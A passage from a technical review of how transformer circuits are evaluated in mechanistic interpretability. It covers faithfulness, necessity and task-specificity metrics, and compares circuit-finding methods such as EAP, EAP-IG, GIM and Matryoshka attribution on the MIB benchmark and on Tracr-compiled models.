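| Induction (repeating an earlier sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs confirm that a circuit can pass. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers, so no circuit from GPT-2 small passed any strict test.

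A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if its scores are close to the model's, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scores 1% below the model would fail, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Passing the first two tests is also weak evidence, since it only means that they did not detect a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tests miss one.

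The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so both inputs of the OR circuit {x₁, x₂} would appear unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality avoids this mistake by allowing other components to be removed first.

Shi and colleagues then deleted edges cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. These edges are unnecessary for running the intact circuit, but some may be backups, which only a completeness test would detect.

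The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. The *sufficiency* test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% as large as the model.

This test is easier to pass than it appears. If random circuits include each edge with a probability of 90%, only about 1 in 200 will contain every edge of a given 50-edge circuit, so most large random circuits lack something essential.

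A circuit passes the test of *partial necessity* if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when those edges could come from anywhere in the model.

Comparing a circuit with random ones of equal size is now a common check. Khadka replaces the circuit with a random set of edges, and Bayat Makou and colleagues use 100 such sets. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also draws the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads, and tests the circuit on prompts not used to choose it. One set of named heads did no better than random heads, or than no heads at all. A larger set of 189 heads gave a margin of 0.89 on one kind of prompt, compared with −0.64 for random heads and 0.55 for the intact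 model. Those heads are clearly not arbitrary, but on their own they produce a larger margin than the model they are supposed to explain.

### Necessity and task specificity

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do without the rest of the model. *Necessity* measures what the model loses without the circuit:

necessity = (F(M) − F(M \ C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, who call this measure *kill*, report it alongside faithfulness because the two can favour different circuits. The OR and AND models show why:

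| Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| One input of the OR model | 1 | 0 |
| One input of the AND model | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs of either model | 1 | 1 |

High faithfulness with low necessity suggests that the circuit lacks a backup. The opposite pattern suggests that it lacks a component it depends on.

Arora and colleagues define "completeness" as (F(M \ C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), which equals 1 minus the necessity, so a perfect circuit scores 0. This score tests only the removal of the whole circuit, while Wang and colleagues' completeness tests the removal of every subset of it. A circuit can therefore be complete by Arora and colleagues' definition but incomplete by Wang and colleagues'.

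Necessity also depends on interactions between the circuit and the rest of the model. The IOI circuit's necessity is 4.75 / 3.68, or 1.29, which would literally mean that the circuit is more necessary than all the heads together.

A large loss may also mean that the circuit contains general-purpose components, whose removal would damage almost any behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues test for this by removing the same circuit on other tasks. Their measure of *task specificity*, which they call *net*, is

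net = min(1, necessity on the target task) − average of max(0, necessity on each other task)

Suppose removing a circuit destroys 90% of the target behaviour and 40% of a second one, and improves a third by 20%. The net score is 0.9 − (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.7. The lower limit of 0 prevents the improvement in the third behaviour from cancelling the damage to the second. The upper limit of 1 prevents an excess like the one seen in IOI from raising the score.

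The measure separates methods that score equally well on necessity. On Qwen3-1.7B, ranking heads by signed EAP-IG scores matched the best methods on necessity for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its circuits for different tasks shared many heads, so removing one task's circuit also damaged performance on the others.

A circuit can have a low net score even if every component belongs in it. For example, a head that detects repeated words may be essential to IOI, but including it would lower the score if it is also useful for several other tasks. The score also depends on which other tasks the researcher chooses. The net score is most informative for someone who wants to disable one behaviour without harming others.

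### Predicting where the model will fail

Researchers can test their explanation without ablating anything. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small finds the right name by avoiding the one that occurs twice. If so, repeating the right name as well should make the model less accurate. They added a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, this happened on 0.4% of prompts, so merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors.

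This result supports the explanation of what the circuit does, but not the exact list of heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, a behavior their analysis doesn't cover.

### What to report about a circuit

A claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour should come with:

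- **The exact test:** whether it ablated components or edges, at which positions, with what replacement and on which prompts.
- **Four raw averages:** F(M), F(C), F(M \ C) and F(∅). Readers can use them to calculate faithfulness, necessity and the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model.
- **The spread across prompts**, including the worst cases.
- **The completeness search:** which subsets the researchers removed, how they chose them and the largest gap they found.
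- **A comparison with random circuits** of the same size and from the same layers, on prompts not used to find the circuit.
- **The damage to other tasks**, if the claim is that the circuit is specific to one behaviour.

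## Comparing circuit-finding methods on benchmarks

Because studies test their circuits in different ways, their scores can't show which circuit-finding method works best. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, gives every method the same models, prompts and ablations. In its *circuit localization* track, the models do four tasks, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe:

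- IOI;
- adding or subtracting two numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as what colour a box is, given that the box is brown;
- multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, from an easy and a hard set called ARC.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses only combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. This leaves twelve, counting addition and subtraction separately.

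Each method assigns a score to every component or edge. MIB keeps the highest-scoring 0.1%, then 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and calculates the normalised faithfulness of each resulting circuit. Everything outside the circuit takes its activation from a paired prompt with a different right answer. The organisers keep one set of test prompts private. For IOI, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

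### One curve, two summaries

MIB summarises the curve of faithfulness against circuit size with two numbers. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and a perfect score is 0.

Both areas use a linear scale for circuit size, so large circuits dominate them. If we join the points with straight lines, the four smallest circuits together receive 1.4% of the weight, the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together receive 60%, and the full model receives 25%. As *Matryoshka attribution* points out, even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit is the full model.

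Here are two invented curves, with the same faithfulness for all the circuits in each group:

| | 0.1% to 1% of edges | 2% to 10% | 20% and 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.61 |

Method A's circuits behave almost exactly like the model. Method B's larger circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, so B has the better CPR and the worse CMD. The two metrics can rank methods differently only when circuits overshoot the model in this way, because CPR and CMD add up to 1 for any curve that never rises above 1.

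A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. Suppose that one head adds 3 to the logit difference and a second head subtracts 1, so the model's logit difference is 2. On a corrupted prompt with the two names swapped, both contributions change sign and the logit difference is −2. If the circuit contains only the first head, the second head is set to its corrupted activation, which adds 1. The circuit's logit difference is then 4, and its faithfulness is (4 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 1.5.

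A CPR above 1 therefore means that the circuits, averaged over size, prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help with a task, but they misdescribe the model because they leave out components that weaken this preference. In IOI, a method could raise its CPR by leaving out the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues count as part of the circuit.

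### Gradient methods

Edin and colleagues ran GIM, which modifies the backward pass to account for interactions, on MIB's public test prompts. They scored edges and averaged over all the combinations of model and task:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | about 0.72 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG in every combination, but on CMD it was level with EAP-IG and barely ahead of plain EAP.

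The two columns describe different circuits because Edin and colleagues followed MIB's practice of ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A curve with an average height of 2.13 is at least 1.13 away from 1 on average, so it couldn't have a CMD of 0.07. They suggest that GIM may do better on CPR because it better distinguishes helpful edges from harmful ones. If so, these results are weak evidence that GIM recovers important components that EAP had scored too low. A method that recovered such components should also produce better circuits when ranking by absolute score, at least at small sizes, but CMD gives small circuits almost no weight.

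Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it can penalize a method for correctly detecting a strongly harmful edge. The method gives the edge a high absolute score, so the edge enters the circuit early and lowers the circuit's faithfulness. This objection is reasonable for small circuits, but larger circuits need the harmful edge to match the model, and they largely determine the CMD score.

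Researchers don't agree on which number to report. Edin and colleagues put CPR in their main results and CMD in an appendix, while Arora and colleagues report CMD for their tests of RelP on Llama-3.1.

Measuring each edge exactly doesn't guarantee a better circuit. Exact patching of single edges is too slow for the larger models, but results exist for three combinations:

| CPR | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
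|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

On Qwen-2.5, the exact scores gave worse circuits than either gradient method. They also had a CMD of 0.49 on IOI, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. We would expect this if interactions between edges matter, since EAP-IG changes all the components together. But two results from one small model can't rule out other explanations.

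In 2025, MIB's organisers held a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues report that the best CPR scores came from Mondorf and colleagues, who averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. Nikankin and colleagues, who filtered out edges with unstable signs, did especially well on CMD, though their score on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. A third team scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges. Its method reached a CPR of 2.24 on the usual worked example, IOI in GPT-2 small, but only 0.35 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, so success on that example is a poor guide to other models.

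### Matryoshka attribution and overshoot

Matryoshka attribution, which learns one ranking for circuits of every size, has since raised the best CPR substantially. In September 2026 it ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard, which uses the private prompts, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with the runner-up's 1.95. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task.

The full model makes up a quarter of that average and always has a faithfulness of 1. For the average to reach 5.6, the faithfulness of the smaller circuits must average about 7, weighted by size, so they don't closely reproduce the model's behaviour. Matryoshka attribution was trained on this benchmark to maximise the logit difference, so it naturally overshoots.

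*Matryoshka attribution* itself criticises CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at one circuit size can make up for poor faithfulness at another. The paper therefore adds a score called *compactness*, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the clean prompt's answer a higher logit than the corrupted prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Once the clean prompt's answer has the higher logit, widening the gap does not raise the score.

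Matryoshka attribution did better than integrated gradients on compactness or nearly as well, depending on whether the circuits consisted of heads, neurons or other parts. It overtook integrated gradients when training used small circuits more often, but this lowered its CPR somewhat. Older mask methods trained for a single circuit size had high CPR, but their circuits were less compact than those from simple attribution patching. The large lead on CPR therefore becomes modest or disappears when the score measures whether small circuits give the right answer.

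### Giving more weight to small circuits

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different summary, the *circuit recognition score* (CRS). Unlike CPR, it caps faithfulness at 1 and averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

With MIB's ten sizes, the four smallest circuits get 39% of the weight instead of 1.4%. In the invented example, method A has a CRS of 0.81 and method B has 0.61, because B's small circuits do nothing and its overshoot doesn't add to its score.

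CRS can also disagree with CMD. On subject-verb agreement in a Qwen3 model, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compared a ranking whose smallest circuits already worked with one whose circuits did nothing until they contained about 1% of the components, and then overshot:

| | Works early | Works late |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CRS | 0.76 | 0.59 |

CRS is better suited to finding a small circuit, but it can't detect overshoot. A circuit with three times the model's preference scores the same as one that matches the model.

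They then compared their own method, JuntaLearner, which ablates learned sets of components, with the published circuits from Matryoshka attribution on MIB's public test prompts. They added up 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, so a perfect total would be 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 (an average CMD of 0.24) and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0 (an average CMD of 0.92). By this measure, Matryoshka attribution's circuits are further from the model than random ones usually are, mostly because they overshoot. These averages are not comparable with GIM's 0.07, which comes from ranking edges by absolute score.

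Matryoshka attribution, which was trained for faithfulness, had the higher CPR. It also had the higher CRS for faithfulness, because its circuits became faithful at smaller sizes. JuntaLearner, which was trained for necessity, did better on necessity and task specificity under all three summaries.

The JuntaLearner results come from one training run per combination, with almost no tuning on MIB. Some of the necessity and specificity scores are based on as few as 17 prompt pairs.

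### Exact ablation of single heads does almost as well

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ran a larger comparison on attention heads alone, covering five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average CRS over the 15 combinations:

| Ranking | Necessity | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
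| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising effect, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact noising effect, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Ablating each head separately and ranking the heads by signed effect does almost as well as JuntaLearner with one configuration per model. The differences are 0.01 or less. Ranking by the signed exact effects instead of their absolute values gains 0.07 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in this table therefore comes from measuring effects accurately and keeping their sign, and very little comes from accounting for interactions.

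The tuned version does better, but the comparison favours it. For each task and measure, it uses the highest-scoring of the 24 to 76 configurations the researchers tried, and an exact noising effect can't be tuned this way.

Training on sets improved JuntaLearner, but part of the improvement may come from correcting for errors in its approximate gradients. Exact ablation doesn't have these errors.

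The results also differed between models, which the average doesn't show. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner beat every other ranking on all three measures with the five tasks pooled. On GPT-2 small, it was within a few hundredths of signed noising and signed EAP on nearly every task. GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so one might have expected a method that accounts for backups to gain most there.

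Signed EAP also beats signed EAP-IG in this table, although EAP-IG has a much higher CPR on MIB. The two comparisons use different tasks, summarise the curve differently, and differ in whether they score heads or edges. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so a researcher choosing between the methods can't rely on either comparison alone.

### What a missing backup costs

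MIB's two official scores both measure faithfulness, so a method that omits all the backups scores almost as well on IOI as one that includes them. It may even score higher at small circuit sizes, because other components take the backups' places. A necessity score would be more likely to reveal the omission, but MIB doesn't include one.

Differences between methods on MIB may also have little to do with attention heads. *Matryoshka attribution* compared its ranking with those of weaker gradient methods and found that they differed clearly for MLP layers but not for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating just the first MLP layer destroys the behaviour on IOI prompts, and it destroys the other tasks too. A method that correctly ranks a layer with such a large effect can improve its faithfulness score a lot without finding any backup heads.

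### Benchmarks with almost no interactions

Checking a method's circuit against a known answer would be better. *Tracr* makes this possible by compiling short programs into transformer weights, so its users know exactly which components carry out each step. *InterpBench* is a collection of small transformers with known circuits, and its repository includes 129 Tracr programs.

In their work on multiple mediators, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the model for all 129 programs. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Noising and denoising then give the same score, so testing on these 99 programs can't show whether a method handles components that score high in one direction and low in the other.

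The interaction vanishes because Tracr stores the program's variables in separate directions of the residual stream, and each step reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the steps that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these steps also reads something else that differs between the two prompts.

For example, suppose a step compares two counts, outputting 1 if a text contains more *a*s than *b*s and 0 otherwise. The clean text has three *a*s and one *b*, and the corrupted text has no *a*s and four *b*s. Patching the corrupted count of *a*s into the clean run changes the output from 1 to 0, so the noising effect is 1. Restoring the clean count in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, because three is less than four. The denoising effect is therefore 0, and the interaction is 1.

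If the corrupted text had only two *b*s, restoring the count would raise the output to 1 and the interaction would be 0. So a program that can produce interactions doesn't produce them on every pair of inputs. In the 30 remaining programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that models compiled from programs probably don't reflect the interactions in real transformers. Their measurements don't show whether this is also true of InterpBench's own models, which researchers trained, rather than compiled, to follow such programs. MIB's InterpBench test measures how well a method ranks the known circuit's components above the others, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking. Arad and colleagues report 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG when it blends the input embeddings, and 0.81 for EAP-IG when it blends the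 activations inside the model.

MIB's choice of prompts may also reduce the interactions in its real models. Each corrupted prompt must have its own correct answer, which rules out IOI prompts with three unrelated names. Noising and denoising disagree much less when the two names are swapped instead, so methods that correct for interactions have less to correct.
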